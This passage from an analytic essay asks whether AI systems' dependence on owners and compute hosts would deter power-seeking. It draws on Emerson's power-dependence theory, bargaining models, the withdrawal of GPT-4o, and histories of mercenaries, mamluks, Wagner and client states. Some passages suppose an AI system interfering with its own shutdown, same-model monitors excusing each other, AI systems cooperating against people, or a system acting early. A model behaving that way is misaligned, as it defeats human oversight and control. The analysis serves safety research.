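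Having a single host could also help an AI system, because it would have only one owner to satisfy, while a ruler who needs 600 officers has to keep all of them content. If that owner makes a lot of money from the system, or trusts it too much, the owner may never make the one decision that could stop it. The table's figure of 30 percent for one host could just as easily be 1 percent.

### Owners with employees and competitors

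Someone might object that no real owner is a single person, so an owner's power, like a human ruler's, depends on the cooperation of many people. Amazon and SpaceX have thousands of employees, and a decision to cut off a major customer could involve executives, lawyers, sales staff and the technicians who run the machines.

Habits of obedience usually protect a ruler from his subordinates, because officers who refuse him are disobeying a superior. If an AI system runs on a cloud company's hardware, the same habits would help the company switch it off, and management would not need the agreement of 600 technicians to do so. Technicians who switch the system off when management decides to stop it are following orders, and any who refuse risk losing their jobs.

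This changes if management wants to keep the system running. A worried technician is then in much the same position as one of the officers, and would need courage to shut down a large customer without permission. So the number of people in the company matters less than whether those with authority share the technician's worry.

Competition is a more serious difficulty. Suppose two cloud companies could each run a system, and both would prefer it to stop. If one evicts it and the other takes it in, the first loses the rent and the system keeps running. So each might keep hosting it, just as each officer keeps obeying. AI developers have a similar problem if they fear that stopping their system will only hand customers to a rival whose system is no safer.

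Competitors sometimes refuse the same customer without any agreement to do so, as several large hosts reportedly did with Parler, but one willing host was enough to bring the site back. A social network can run on a modest number of ordinary servers, which many companies can provide. Far fewer could supply the specialised chips to run thousands of instances of a very large model, so the owners who would have to refuse such a system are probably a much smaller group than the officers a dictator has to worry about. The owners can also talk to each other without risking arrest for treason, although competition law may limit what they can agree.

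## How to measure dependence between an AI system and its owner

Measuring dependence requires both counting how many people or companies would have to refuse, as with the ruler's 1,000 officers, and estimating what each of them would lose by refusing.

### Emerson's theory

The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling a person or group simply "powerful". Someone may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so he treated power as a property of a relationship. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A:

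P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A supplies, and falls as it gets easier for B to find it elsewhere. B also depends more on A when it is harder to switch. A worker with a job offer in a distant city still depends somewhat on her current employer, because she would have to move to take the offer.

A cloud company's power over a developer equals how much the developer depends on its chips. The developer also has power over the company, equal to how much the company depends on the developer's rent.

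Emerson uses "goal" broadly enough to include rewards that a party gets without consciously seeking them. His theory can therefore apply to an AI system that doesn't consciously want anything, as long as it is working towards something that it can't finish without the chips it runs on.

Power in this sense exists before anyone uses it, but it can be observed only when A demands something that B would rather not do. If a host and a developer have never disagreed about anything important, their history is poor evidence of which one is stronger.

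Emerson illustrates the theory with two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and so take turns. Then a third child, C, moves in and makes friends with A but not B. A now needs B less, so Emerson expects A to start dominating B. He lists four changes that would bring the relationship back towards balance. The last column of the table applies them to an AI system that depends on its owner more than the owner depends on it.

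| Change | Among the children | Between an AI system and its owner |
|---|---|---|
| B wants what A supplies less | B loses interest in playing together | The system needs less compute to do its work |
| B finds alternatives | B makes friends with C | Another host becomes available |
| A wants what B supplies more | B offers A admiration, which A comes to value | Users grow fond of the system |
| A loses alternatives | B and C agree to deal with A as a pair | The owner no longer has another model that can do the work |

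Emerson separates these from "cost reduction", in which B changes its values so that complying hurts less but remains as vulnerable as before to A's next demand. Training an AI system until obedience no longer conflicts with its objective looks like cost reduction, because it makes conflict less likely without changing who could harm whom.

He thought unbalanced relationships were unstable, because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage, which gives the weaker one a reason to change things. But the theory does not predict which of the four changes will follow. This limits its value for forecasting, because an owner would feel very differently about a system that becomes popular with customers than about one that finds a second host.

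### Imbalance and mutual dependence

Emerson also defined power advantage as the difference between the two dependences in a pair, and cohesion as their average. Most later research on organisations focused on power advantage.

Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) argued that mutual dependence and power imbalance have opposite effects, and tested this on mergers between US public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. A company that depends heavily on another can escape that dependence by merging with it. High mutual dependence made such mergers more likely, but power imbalance made them less likely. Gulati and Sytch (2007) explain these results by saying that the stronger company resists the merger, and mutual dependence helps the weaker one overcome the resistance.

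Gulati and Sytch studied how two large US carmakers dealt with their suppliers. A carmaker did worse when a supplier needed it more than it needed the supplier, which was the opposite of what they expected. It did better when the two depended heavily on each other, partly because they worked together more closely and exchanged better information. Piskorski and Casciaro, using data on profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992, suggest why the stronger side can do worse. When mutual dependence is high, an imbalance raises questions of fairness and the two sides trade less, so the stronger side can end up with a larger share of a much smaller gain.

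These results come from companies run by people, who resent unfair treatment, whereas an AI system might not. The distinction is still useful, because an owner's advantage over an AI system does not measure what the owner would lose by switching it off. Suppose we score dependence from 0 to 100. One owner scores 10 and its AI system scores 50, while another owner scores 60 and its system scores 100. Both owners have an advantage of 40 points, but the second would lose six times as much by switching its system off.

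The third premise of the argument from dependence requires that owners can withdraw resources without unbearable losses. The size of those losses depends on the owner's dependence score. Even a score of 100 for the system may not reduce them. Similarly, foreign patrons have sometimes been unwilling to abandon client rulers who could not survive without them.

### "Power to" and "power over"

Emerson's kind of power is always power over someone, while Carlsmith's is a general ability to achieve things. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, calls these "power-over" and "power-to" and points out that only power-over necessarily comes at someone's expense. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich and so able to do more, but the patients become able to do more too.

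Bales uses this to criticise a quick argument for pessimism. The usual reason to expect AI systems to seek power is that it helps with almost any goal. That is a claim about power-to, and people do not necessarily lose power whenever an AI system gains some. A longer argument might still justify pessimism, because a system could take resources that people need or use its abilities to gain control of people.

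An AI system can be able to do a lot but have little power over its owner, or the reverse. If a research model is excellent but has three equally good competitors, its owner can replace it quickly. An outdated program that runs a hospital's payroll can do very little, but if no employee understands how it works, the hospital may tolerate many problems before turning it off.

Power over people doesn't have to harm them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit. He uses "domination" only for illegitimate power over others. An AI system might want power over people to use their labour or to stop them from shutting it down.

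But Bales doubts that force would always be the best way to get either. A system could pay people to work, and trade would give both sides more to lose from a conflict. Using force would give people a reason to retaliate, perhaps by trying to shut the system down with the help of other AI systems. He adds that this route to disempowerment may require systems in a "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to gain power over people but weak enough to have something to gain from human labour or to fear from human interference. A system above that zone would no longer need human labour, though it might still depend on people for chips and electricity.

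### A bargaining example

Emerson did not specify how a party's wants and its alternatives combine, so his theory does not produce numbers, but a simple bargaining model does. Suppose an AI system and its owner produce 100 by working together. If they part, the owner can produce 70 with a substitute, perhaps an older model, and the AI system has nothing. Working together is therefore worth 30 more than parting. If they split that gain evenly, each gets 15 more than it would have alone, so the owner ends up with 85 and the AI system with 15.

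If the staff who knew how to run the older model leave, the value of the substitute falls to 20 and the gain from cooperating rises to 80. Each side gets half of that gain, so the owner has 60 and the AI system has 40, even though the system has become no better at its job. If another host would then accept the system on terms worth 30, the gain shrinks to 50. The owner gets 20 plus 25, or 45, and the system gets 30 plus 25, or 55.

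One way to score dependence here is to subtract what each side could get elsewhere from 100.

| Owner's substitute | AI's other host | Owner gets | AI gets | Owner's dependence | AI's dependence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 85 | 15 | 30 | 100 | 65 |
| 20 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 100 | 90 |
| 20 | 30 | 45 | 55 | 80 | 70 | 75 |

The gap between the two shares always equals the gap between the two dependences. In the middle row the owner still has the advantage, but mutual dependence is highest and a break would seriously harm both sides.

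The even split is an assumption. In some other bargaining models, an alternative affects the split only if it is worth more than half of the total. Under that rule, the owner would get 70 in the first row and each side would get 50 in the other two, so a second host worth 30 would not increase the AI system's share.

It's less obvious what it would mean for an AI system to "get" 40. Any extra money would go to its developer, as the chef's share would have. The system's share might instead be more compute, wider permissions, fewer checks on its work, or a longer life after a newer model is ready.

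An owner who depends on a system may tolerate its breaches without any negotiation. Suppose the system is worth 100 to the owner and breaks a rule, doing 25 in damage. An owner whose substitute is worth 70 will probably keep the system, because the remaining 75 is still better than 70. If the damage is 35, the owner will replace it. An owner whose substitute is worth only 20 has a reason to tolerate damage of up to 80. This is close to Emerson's definition of power as the resistance that one party could overcome. A careful owner might act sooner, since tolerating one breach may lead to others.

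### How owners come to depend on AI systems

A host may depend on a tenant's rent, as SpaceX seems to depend on Anthropic's. This gives the AI system itself only limited protection, because any customer who paid as much would meet the host's need. A developer that sells access to a model depends on the model more directly.

Businesses that build services on a model depend on it too. If a retailer uses one model for customer service, stock control and refunds, replacing it means rewriting the instructions and testing everything again. A substitute may be worth 70 after six months of this work but only 20 right after an emergency switch-off, when none of the work has been done.

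People can also lose the skills they would need to take over. At the factory whose agent orders pumps, for example, nobody may remember which suppliers deliver late if the purchasing clerk left two years ago. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegating work does not by itself disempower people, who may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They are concerned about how those safeguards might stop working. The factory could test its own safeguard by doing its purchasing without the agent for a week.

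Competition lowers the value of a substitute even when the substitute itself stays the same. A developer that goes back to last year's model can keep most of its customers if no competitor has anything better, but many will leave if competitors have newer models, and last year's model may then be worth 20 instead of 70. Developers would each lose less if they withdrew their latest models together. This would be Emerson's fourth change with the owners forming the coalition, and a customer could no longer use one developer's offer against another.

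Finally, users may become attached to one particular model, and OpenAI discovered how strongly in August 2025.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT at the same time. Many users complained that they preferred GPT-4o's warmer manner. Some described the change as losing a friend, and others threatened to cancel their subscriptions. On 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying users would be able to keep GPT-4o. It was back in the app for them by 13 August, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

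On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, which could have been several hundred thousand people given the size of ChatGPT's audience. Some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse the decision.

OpenAI had a substitute for GPT-4o that it considered better, but it had overestimated the substitute's value to some of its customers. The case shows that an owner may find out how much it depends on a model only after withdrawing it. It is not evidence of strategy by an AI system, because GPT-4o is not known to have done anything to bring about its own return.

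The GPT-4o case is weaker evidence that attachment can protect a system for long. The model stayed in the app for about six more months, and most of its users moved on during that time. Bringing it back also cost OpenAI little, because the company had kept the weights and was still running the model for outside developers. A company that withdrew a model because it was dangerous would have much stronger reasons to ignore complaints.

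### Why people may keep too little independence

A working substitute costs money every year but is useful only when something goes wrong, so people may be tempted to let it lapse and hope that AI systems will behave well because they need us. The novelist Samuel Butler suggested something similar in 1863. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a formal model to examine when needing us would lead AI systems to behave well.

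In this model, AI instances belong to lineages that share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can affect a whole lineage. Each instance either spends part of its resources on something useful to people or spends everything on its own replication. After a failure, people restore some instances and try to favour the helpful ones. A lineage that helps people therefore grows more slowly in normal times but recovers better from a failure. No instance has to plan this, because lineages that grow faster over the long run become more common.

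If people judge perfectly which instances were helpful, and restoration is the only reward they offer, natural selection favours a share of helpful behaviour equal to

p/c − (1 − p)h

or zero if the result is negative, and one if it is above one. Here *p* is the chance of a failure in each cycle of training and deployment, *c* is the fraction of its resources that an instance gives up by helping, and *h* is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it.

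In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, the chance of failure is 5 percent, helping carries a 10 percent penalty, and the lineage can't restore itself. The favoured share is then one half. If the lineage could restore itself half as well as people can restore it, the share would drop to 2.5 percent. With the original numbers, helpful behaviour disappears if people correctly tell helpful instances from selfish ones less than about 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

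An AI lineage that depends on people gains by helping them only if people reserve some of their support for lineages that help.

Lo and Zhao then consider whether people would keep making that effort. Checking how AI systems behave takes effort, while the good behaviour it produces benefits everyone, including those who never check. If everyone benefits equally, people who don't check do better than those who do, and people eventually stop checking. If those who check also get some private benefit, checking can continue, but only when enough people are already doing it.

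The same problem could arise with a firm's ability to work without AI. Imagine 100 firms that all use one model. Each firm that could manage without it makes the developer a little more willing to withdraw the model when something goes wrong. Suppose keeping this ability costs a firm 3 a year and is worth 0.1 a year to each of the 100 firms. If every firm paid, each would spend 3 and gain 10. But each firm's own payment brings it only 0.1, so none of them pays.

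In Lo and Zhao's model, if AI lineages can't restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population also weakens the AI population, and under its assumptions AI can't drive human numbers to zero.

This is a theory about incentives. Lo and Zhao say their thresholds are theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because the quantities in them are hard to estimate. The model also treats checking as an inherited trait, but governments can require it, as Texas requires some utilities to install equipment for disconnecting large users. Selection may also be slow. In simulations of what happens after human controls end, AI behaviour typically took 12 to 45 human generations to approach its long-run level. Companies drop expensive backups much faster than that, but governments would have plenty of time to change the rules.

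### One model or all of them

Owners depend mostly on AI in general, and much less on any single model. If a model misbehaves, its owner can usually switch to a competitor's model or an older one. This is a good objection to the idea that an AI system could become too valuable to switch off. GPT-4o, for example, was retired even though few models have had such devoted users.

A model's bargaining share depends on whether the models that could replace it would stop too. Suppose five models can do the same work, which is worth 100, and switching between them costs 5. The substitute for any one model is then worth 95, and an even split of the difference gives that model 2.5. But if all five had to stop at the same time, the substitute would be whatever people could do by themselves. If that is worth 20, the five models together get 40.

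Replacing a faulty model may not remove the fault. The obvious replacement is often a newer or older version from the same developer, which may have learned the same bad behaviour from similar training. Competitors' models may share the fault too, if their developers used similar methods. The owner would then need to stop several models at once.

Models might also cooperate with each other. Bales thinks this would depend on, among other things, whether they can reason well enough to cooperate, whether people have anything to offer them, and whether they have better ways of making agreements with each other than with people. People could also use some AI systems against others. A lone system that expects its owner to find a better model soon is in a weak and worsening position, which might make it comply or give it a reason to act early.

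## Rulers who depended on hired or enslaved soldiers

Many rulers have relied on soldiers who were not their own subjects. Some hired foreigners, some borrowed an ally's troops, and some bought slaves and trained them to fight. All these rulers held power through a force that could leave or turn on them, so their cases are a good test of the argument from dependence.

### Machiavelli's warning

The best-known warning against such soldiers is in *The Prince*, which Niccolò Machiavelli (1916 edition) wrote around 1513. He had a stake in the question because, as an official in Florence, he had raised a militia to replace the city's mercenaries. Spanish professionals routed the militia at Prato in 1512.

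Machiavelli thinks mercenaries are unreliable because pay is a poor reason to die. They stay in the field only for "a trifle of stipend", so they are happy to serve in peacetime but run when a serious enemy arrives. He also worries about their captains, because a bad one loses the war and a good one may turn on his employer in pursuit of his own greatness.

Florence employed the English captain Sir John Hawkwood, who never seized the city. Machiavelli argues that Hawkwood's loyalty "cannot be proved", because he never conquered anything for Florence, and that if he had won, the Florentines would have been at his mercy. Venice's captain Carmagnola beat the Duke of Milan and then seemed to lose interest in the war. The Venetians no longer expected to win under him but did not dare let him go, so they killed him in 1432.

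One objection is that anyone with an army might behave like this. Machiavelli answers that a prince can lead his own troops, and a republic can send a citizen, recall him if he does badly and hold him to the law if he does well. This isn't wholly convincing, because Julius Caesar was a Roman citizen commanding Roman legions, and he used them to take over Rome.

The chapter also describes how the captains changed Italian warfare to suit themselves rather than the states that employed them. They had no land and lived on their pay, so they could not afford many soldiers, and a small number of infantry gave them little standing. They therefore belittled infantry and promoted cavalry, until an army of 20,000 might have fewer than 2,000 foot soldiers. They also avoided night attacks and winter campaigns.

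Troops on loan from another ruler, which Machiavelli calls auxiliaries, are worse than mercenaries. A ruler finds and pays mercenaries himself, and the man he puts in charge needs time to gain enough authority to harm him. Auxiliaries arrive as a complete army that already obeys someone else. The ruler who called them in is ruined if they lose and becomes their captive if they win. Machiavelli's example is the emperor of Constantinople, who brought 10,000 Turks into Greece to fight his neighbours, and they refused to leave after the war.

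He also describes how an employer can lose the ability to do without hired troops, much as a factory that leaves purchasing to others can lose the ability to buy its own pumps. Charles VII of France set up a native infantry, but his son Louis XI abolished it and hired Swiss soldiers instead. French cavalry got so used to fighting beside the Swiss that they no longer seemed able to win without them.

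Machiavelli picked his cases to make a point, and plenty of hired soldiers were loyal. Bartolomeo Colleoni commanded Venice's army for about twenty years without trying to take the city, and in 1792 several hundred Swiss guards died defending the French king's palace in Paris. The cases below can therefore show how a hired force turns on its employer, but they can't show how often this happens.

### Carthage's unpaid army

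Carthage lost its first war with Rome in 241 BC. It owed the Romans 3,200 talents of silver, 1,000 of them immediately, and it owed back pay to about 20,000 foreign soldiers who had fought for it in Sicily. An officer named Gesco shipped the soldiers to Africa in small groups, spaced so that the government could pay each group and send it home before the next one landed.

The government kept them all in Carthage instead, hoping that the assembled army would accept less than it was owed. When the soldiers became disorderly, the government moved them to the town of Sicca and made them take their families and belongings, losing its best guarantee of their good behaviour. A general then went to Sicca to explain that Carthage was too poor to pay them in full.

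Fenton, in *Mercenaries as Laborers*, asks whether what followed was a labour dispute, and the early months look like one. Talks went on through August and September. In October the army marched to Tunis, within a day's walk of Carthage, and the frightened government agreed to pay everything. The soldiers then asked for the value of their lost horses, and then for years of grain rations at the highest wartime price.

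Gesco arrived with the money and began to pay the men, one nationality at a time. Two of them had good reasons to fear a settlement. Spendius was a runaway Roman slave whose master could have had him tortured to death. Mathos, a Libyan, had been a leader of the protests and expected Carthage to punish him. He told the other Libyans that once the foreigners had taken their pay and gone home, Carthage would take revenge on those who stayed. In November the soldiers arrested Gesco and seized the money.

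Carthage habitually hired soldiers who spoke different languages, which made it harder for them to plot together but also almost impossible to calm them down. No general could address the whole army, and some officers mistranslated the general's words, by accident or on purpose.

The soldiers soon found other people to pay them. Carthage had been taking half the crops of Libyan farmers to finance the war, and some 70,000 Libyans joined the revolt. Women gave their jewellery, and the rebels collected enough to cover all the arrears and carry on fighting. Carthage lost its army and much of its revenue and food supply at the same time.

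Carthage survived because it had other support. Some of its mercenaries had received their pay and stayed loyal, and it armed its own citizens. The general Hamilcar Barca led about 10,000 men and 70 elephants, and a Numidian nobleman brought him 2,000 more men. Rome let its merchants supply Carthage but not the rebels. Hiero, the king of Syracuse, also sent help because he wanted Rome to have a rival.

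Hamilcar cut the rebels' supply lines and forced them to abandon their siege of Carthage. He later trapped tens of thousands of them in the hills until they were eating their prisoners. The rebels' dependence on supplies helped defeat them, but this took more than three years, and in that time Carthage came close to destruction and permanently lost Sardinia.

Nearly all of this comes from Polybius, a Greek historian who wrote about a century later. Fenton notes that Polybius contrasts the mercenaries with civilised people, which is a reason to treat his account of their motives with some caution. The basic sequence of debt, delay, mutiny and siege is not in serious doubt.

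### Father and son in Milan

Francesco Sforza, the most successful hired captain of his time, ruled much of the March of Ancona in central Italy in the early 1440s while also fighting for other states. Florence and Venice paid his troops, so he had to use them where those cities wanted and could not leave enough men behind to protect his own towns. By August 1447 he had lost nearly all of these towns, and he sold the last one to the pope for 35,000 florins.

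In the same month Duke Filippo Maria Visconti of Milan died without a male heir. Sforza had married his daughter and hoped to succeed him, but the citizens proclaimed a republic. The republic was at war with Venice and had only about a quarter of the duke's revenue. Within weeks it hired Sforza, under a contract that let him keep only one captured city, either Brescia or Verona.

Milan needed a general who could beat Venice but had good reason to fear anyone that capable. Pavia, which had just broken away from Milan, offered to make Sforza its lord. His contract ruled this out, but Pavia would otherwise have gone over to Venice, so Milan reluctantly let him have the city, along with its arsenal and river fleet. When he went on to capture Piacenza, the Milanese celebrated for three days but grew more afraid of him. Some of their leaders tried to make peace with Venice without telling him.

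In September 1448 Sforza crushed the Venetian army at Caravaggio. A month later he made a deal with Venice and turned on Milan. Venice abandoned him in 1449 and made peace with Milan. But by then he had Pavia, Cremona and other towns to live on, and he kept up his blockade. In February 1450 a hungry crowd overthrew the republic's government, and Milan accepted him as duke.

Sforza had lost the March of Ancona because he relied on other people's money. But losing Venetian support in 1449 hardly slowed him down, because he had used a little over a year as Milan's employee to acquire a base of his own.

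His son Ludovico was the one hiring the soldiers. Louis XII of France drove him out of Milan in 1499, and Ludovico came back early in 1500 with an army made up largely of hired Swiss. The French army that met him at Novara that April had about 10,000 Swiss of its own.

Ludovico was running out of money, which was dangerous with Swiss troops. The Swiss National Museum's *Zenith of Swiss Power* (2022) quotes a warning that they "will never take promises in lieu of cash". The French king also had a treaty with the Swiss cantons, the soldiers' home states, which did not want Swiss to fight Swiss. On 8 April Ludovico's Swiss refused to fight and arranged to go home. History of War's *Battle of Novara, 8 April 1500* calls the result "an easy French victory". Ludovico tried to slip out among the Swiss in disguise, but the French caught him on 10 April, and he died a prisoner in France in 1508.

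It is hard to tell whether lack of pay or the wishes of the cantons did more to end Ludovico's rule. If it was mainly the cantons, he might have lost his army even with a full treasury, because his soldiers also answered to them. Either way, he is the best case here for the argument from dependence. He had a claim to Milan, a plan and an army in the field, but he lost power when the army refused to fight.

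### Soldiers who were property

Buying soldiers seems to avoid the problems that worried Machiavelli. A slave from a distant country has no local family, land or other employer, and he depends on his owner for food, rank and protection.

The caliph al-Mu'tasim, who ruled the Islamic empire from 833 to 842, built up a guard of Turks from Central Asia. Many came to him as slaves, although historians disagree about how many legally remained slaves. The guards got on badly with the people of Baghdad, and in 836 he moved his capital and the guards up the Tigris to Samarra.

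Turkish commanders helped choose al-Mu'tasim's son al-Mutawakkil as caliph in 847. The new caliph spent much of his reign trying to weaken them. He had one leading commander arrested and killed, recruited other troops, and in 861 ordered another commander's estates confiscated. In December of that year, Turkish guards killed al-Mutawakkil in his palace at night. His son al-Muntasir took the throne immediately and was probably part of the plot. Al-Mutawakkil had insulted him in public and seemed likely to disinherit him.

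Soldiers or rivals killed three of the next four caliphs over the following nine years. One of them, al-Mu'tazz, fell in 869 because he could not pay the troops. But no Turkish commander made himself caliph. The soldiers needed a member of the ruling family whose claim other people accepted, as Hume's account of authority would predict, and they needed officials who could collect taxes. Their need for a caliph did not protect any particular caliph from being killed.

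In 1239, the year before al-Salih Ayyub became sultan of Egypt, most of his troops deserted him, but a small band of slave soldiers stayed. He then bought many more, mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and housed a regiment of them on an island in the Nile. Such soldiers were called mamluks, an Arabic word for something owned. A mamluk usually gained his freedom when he finished training, so by 1250 many in the regiment were former slaves, but they still owed loyalty to the man who had bought and freed them.

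Al-Salih died in November 1249, during a French invasion, and his mamluks did much to defeat the French. The regiment seems to have been loyal to al-Salih, but his son Turanshah did not inherit that loyalty. He arrived from northern Mesopotamia after his father's death, gave important posts to his own followers and threatened the regiment's leaders. They killed him in May 1250. Mamluk commanders then ruled Egypt until 1517 and kept buying young slaves to fill their ranks.

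An owner could sell or punish a slave, but if the slave was armed, enforcing that right took other armed men. The guards at Samarra and on the Nile lived and trained together, so they were much less isolated than the officer in the earlier example, who dares not refuse an order because he can't tell what 999 others will do. The rulers also had few other troops close enough to save them. They might have survived if the guards had been divided, or if a loyal regiment had been camped nearby.

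Both al-Mutawakkil and Turanshah were trying to reduce their reliance on the guard when it killed them. The Ottoman sultans had the same difficulty with the Janissaries, an infantry corps that had begun as a slave army. In 1807 the Janissaries helped overthrow Selim III, who was building a separate army. In 1826 Mahmud II, who had enough loyal artillery, shelled their barracks and abolished the corps. A second force was the right remedy in both reigns, but Selim's was too weak when the Janissaries moved against him.

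### Wagner's march on Moscow

The Wagner Group was a Russian private army that fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. Its head, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had grown rich from state catering contracts. Russian law did not recognise private military companies, so Wagner had almost no official status. It still recruited tens of thousands of men, many of them from prisons, and led the long assault on the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut.

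The Russian state paid for nearly all of this. President Vladimir Putin said after the mutiny that the government had fully financed Wagner, and that in the year to May 2023 it had spent just over 86 billion roubles, about $1 billion, on the fighters' wages and bonuses. Wagner also got its shells from the defence ministry. In early May Prigozhin released a video in which he stood among dead fighters and shouted that the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, were depriving his men of ammunition.

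On 10 June Shoigu ordered all "volunteer" units to sign contracts with the ministry by 1 July, which would have put Wagner under the command of the men Prigozhin had been insulting for months. Prigozhin refused the next day, and on 13 June Putin publicly backed the contracts.

On the evening of 23 June Prigozhin claimed that the ministry had fired missiles at Wagner camps, and he announced a march to remove the military leadership. The ministry denied the attack. Early the next morning his men occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, a command centre for the war in Ukraine, and met almost no resistance. Another column drove north towards Moscow. Putin went on television and called the mutiny treason. Wagner shot down several military aircraft and killed more than ten airmen, but few troops on the ground tried to stop it.

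That evening, about a day after the mutiny began, Prigozhin ordered his forces to turn back. By his account, the leading vehicles were about 200 kilometres from Moscow. Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, had helped arrange a deal. The Russian authorities would drop the criminal case, Prigozhin would move to Belarus, and fighters who had stayed out of the mutiny could sign contracts with the ministry.

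In July the defence ministry said it had collected more than 2,000 pieces of military equipment and over 2,500 tonnes of ammunition from Wagner. On 23 August Prigozhin died when his plane crashed north-west of Moscow.

Prigozhin said two days after the march that Wagner had been due to cease to exist on 1 July, that almost none of his men had agreed to sign, and that he had wanted to prevent its destruction rather than overthrow the government. He had obvious reasons to play down his aims, but the timing fits his account, since he rebelled one week before the deadline, while he still had an army. Wagner depended almost entirely on its employer, and the approaching end of its independence seems to have made it more dangerous.

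It is less clear why he stopped. No part of the regular army had joined him, and he could not have expected more wages or shells from the state he was attacking. He had enough supplies for a march but probably not for a war, so his dependence on the state may have shortened the mutiny, though it did not prevent it.

### Whether the AI system is the ruler or the army

These stories support opposite conclusions about AI, depending on which part the AI system plays.

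The argument from dependence treats the AI system as the ruler and the companies that supply its chips and electricity as the soldiers. The system is then in Ludovico's position at Novara. It may have excellent plans, but it can't carry them out after its suppliers leave. On this reading, the history of hired soldiers is reassuring, at least where the suppliers want to leave and are able to.

If the AI system is compared to the army, people are the rulers. They give it work they cannot do themselves, or no longer can, and supply its compute, as Carthage was supposed to supply wages. The warning is then for people, as the employer. Carthage and the Russian government both had forces that depended on their money and marched on the capital anyway.

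The second reading is closer to how people use AI systems today, since the systems follow instructions and their owners rely on the results. It also makes the first premise harder to defend, that human power-seekers succeeded with resources they controlled. Francesco Sforza was on Milan's payroll when he began his rise to become its duke, and the mamluks owed their training and rank to the sultan whose son they killed. Sforza and the mamluks did control their weapons, so the premise is not simply false, but it can't mean that successful power-seekers were independent from the start.

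Machiavelli's remark about Hawkwood also fits the second reading. An AI system that has never had a realistic chance to take power has given little evidence of what it would do if it had one. Machiavelli's distinction between mercenaries and auxiliaries may also be useful to a business that pays for access to another company's model. The business did not choose the model's training, and the developer can change or withdraw the model, so the business is closer to a prince with borrowed troops than to one who recruited his own.

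### Pay and weapons

The parallel between soldiers and AI systems holds in some respects and fails in others.

| | Hired or enslaved soldiers | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| When support stops | They keep their weapons and training | The instance stops running |
| Acting together | They need trust, a common language and somewhere to meet | Instances with the same weights may reason alike, but need a way to communicate |
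| Finding another supporter | They can walk to another employer | Someone has to run the weights on other chips |
| Reasons to rebel | Unpaid wages, fear of punishment, ambition | Depends on its training; it may have none |
| The employer without them | Open to attack | Loses the work they did, which may or may not be vital |

The first row matters most because cutting off soldiers' pay angers them without disarming them. When Carthage failed to pay its soldiers, they still had their swords and could march to Tunis. When Venice dropped Francesco Sforza, he still had an army outside Milan. An AI instance needs chips for every step of its work, so an owner who takes them away also removes its means of fighting back.

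A better comparison for switching off an AI system is Machiavelli's account of Hiero of Syracuse, who later helped Carthage. Hiero decided that he could neither keep his mercenaries nor let them go, so he had them all killed and from then on fought with his own men. He gave the mercenaries no notice, did not leave them armed, and had other soldiers to replace them. The Russian government, by contrast, gave Wagner three weeks' notice while the force still had its tanks.

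The soldiers' record overstates the danger from an AI system whose owner can switch it off without warning. It becomes more relevant when the system can interfere with its own shutdown. Suppose a company uses one AI system to manage the security of its data centre, including the accounts that staff need in order to shut machines down. If the staff decide to stop that system, they need accounts that it controls, which puts them in roughly the position al-Mutawakkil was in with his guard. An independent way to cut the power would protect them as a loyal regiment nearby would protect a ruler from his guard.

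Copies of a model could also resemble the Swiss at Novara, who served in both armies. A company might run one instance to do a job and another instance of the same model to monitor it. If the monitor tends to excuse behaviour that it would have chosen itself, the company would do better to use a different model for monitoring.

The comparison with soldiers is weakest on motives. Spendius expected torture, Mathos expected reprisals, and the Samarra guards had estates to lose. An AI system might have no objective that being switched off would frustrate, and then it would have no reason to mutiny, however strong its position. If it has such an objective, the history of hired troops suggests that needing its owner's support would not be enough to keep it obedient. Unlike a soldier, though, it can't act once that support is gone, and that would restrain it.

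## Rulers who depended on foreign patrons

A foreign government that supplies a ruler with money, weapons, advisers or protection can ruin him from a distance by withdrawing that support. Political scientists call the government a patron and the ruler its client. In return for its support, the patron expects the client to fight a common enemy or take its advice. Hired soldiers, by contrast, are dangerous to a ruler because they are armed and close by. An AI system on rented chips is probably more like a client ruler than a ruler with hired soldiers, because a cloud company, like a patron, can do harm just by withdrawing what it supplies.

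### When aid buys compliance

The United States has often paid for a client's army and found that it could not control the client's policies. *The Forgotten Front* (Ladwig 2017) studies three governments that fought rebels with American help: the Philippines from 1946 to 1954, South Vietnam under Ngo Dinh Diem, and El Salvador from 1979. In each country, Ladwig looked for disputes in which the government opposed a reform and the United States tried to change its mind.

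These governments had good reasons to resist. In an interview for Good Authority's *The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency* (2016), Ladwig explains that the usual American advice, such as ending patronage politics or simplifying the army's chain of command, can threaten a local government as much as the rebels do. A president who keeps his generals loyal by promoting friends takes a risk if he promotes on merit instead, even if the army then fights better.

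Ladwig compares two ways a patron can put pressure on a client. Under inducement, the patron gives generous aid and public support first, hoping that a confident client will then reform. Under conditionality, it gives aid only if the client does something specific. Byers (2018), in *The Forgotten Front (Book Review)*, summarises Ladwig's finding that clients almost always complied when the aid had conditions, and never when the United States offered only inducements.

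El Salvador is the most useful of the three cases because American policy there kept changing. President Carter attached conditions to aid and had some success. The Reagan administration dropped them and got little in return. At the end of 1983 Vice President George H. W. Bush secretly delivered an ultimatum that aid would end without certain reforms, and a period of reform followed. Washington then eased the pressure, the reforms stopped and political violence returned. When Bush became president he brought conditions back, and the Salvadoran government negotiated with the rebels.

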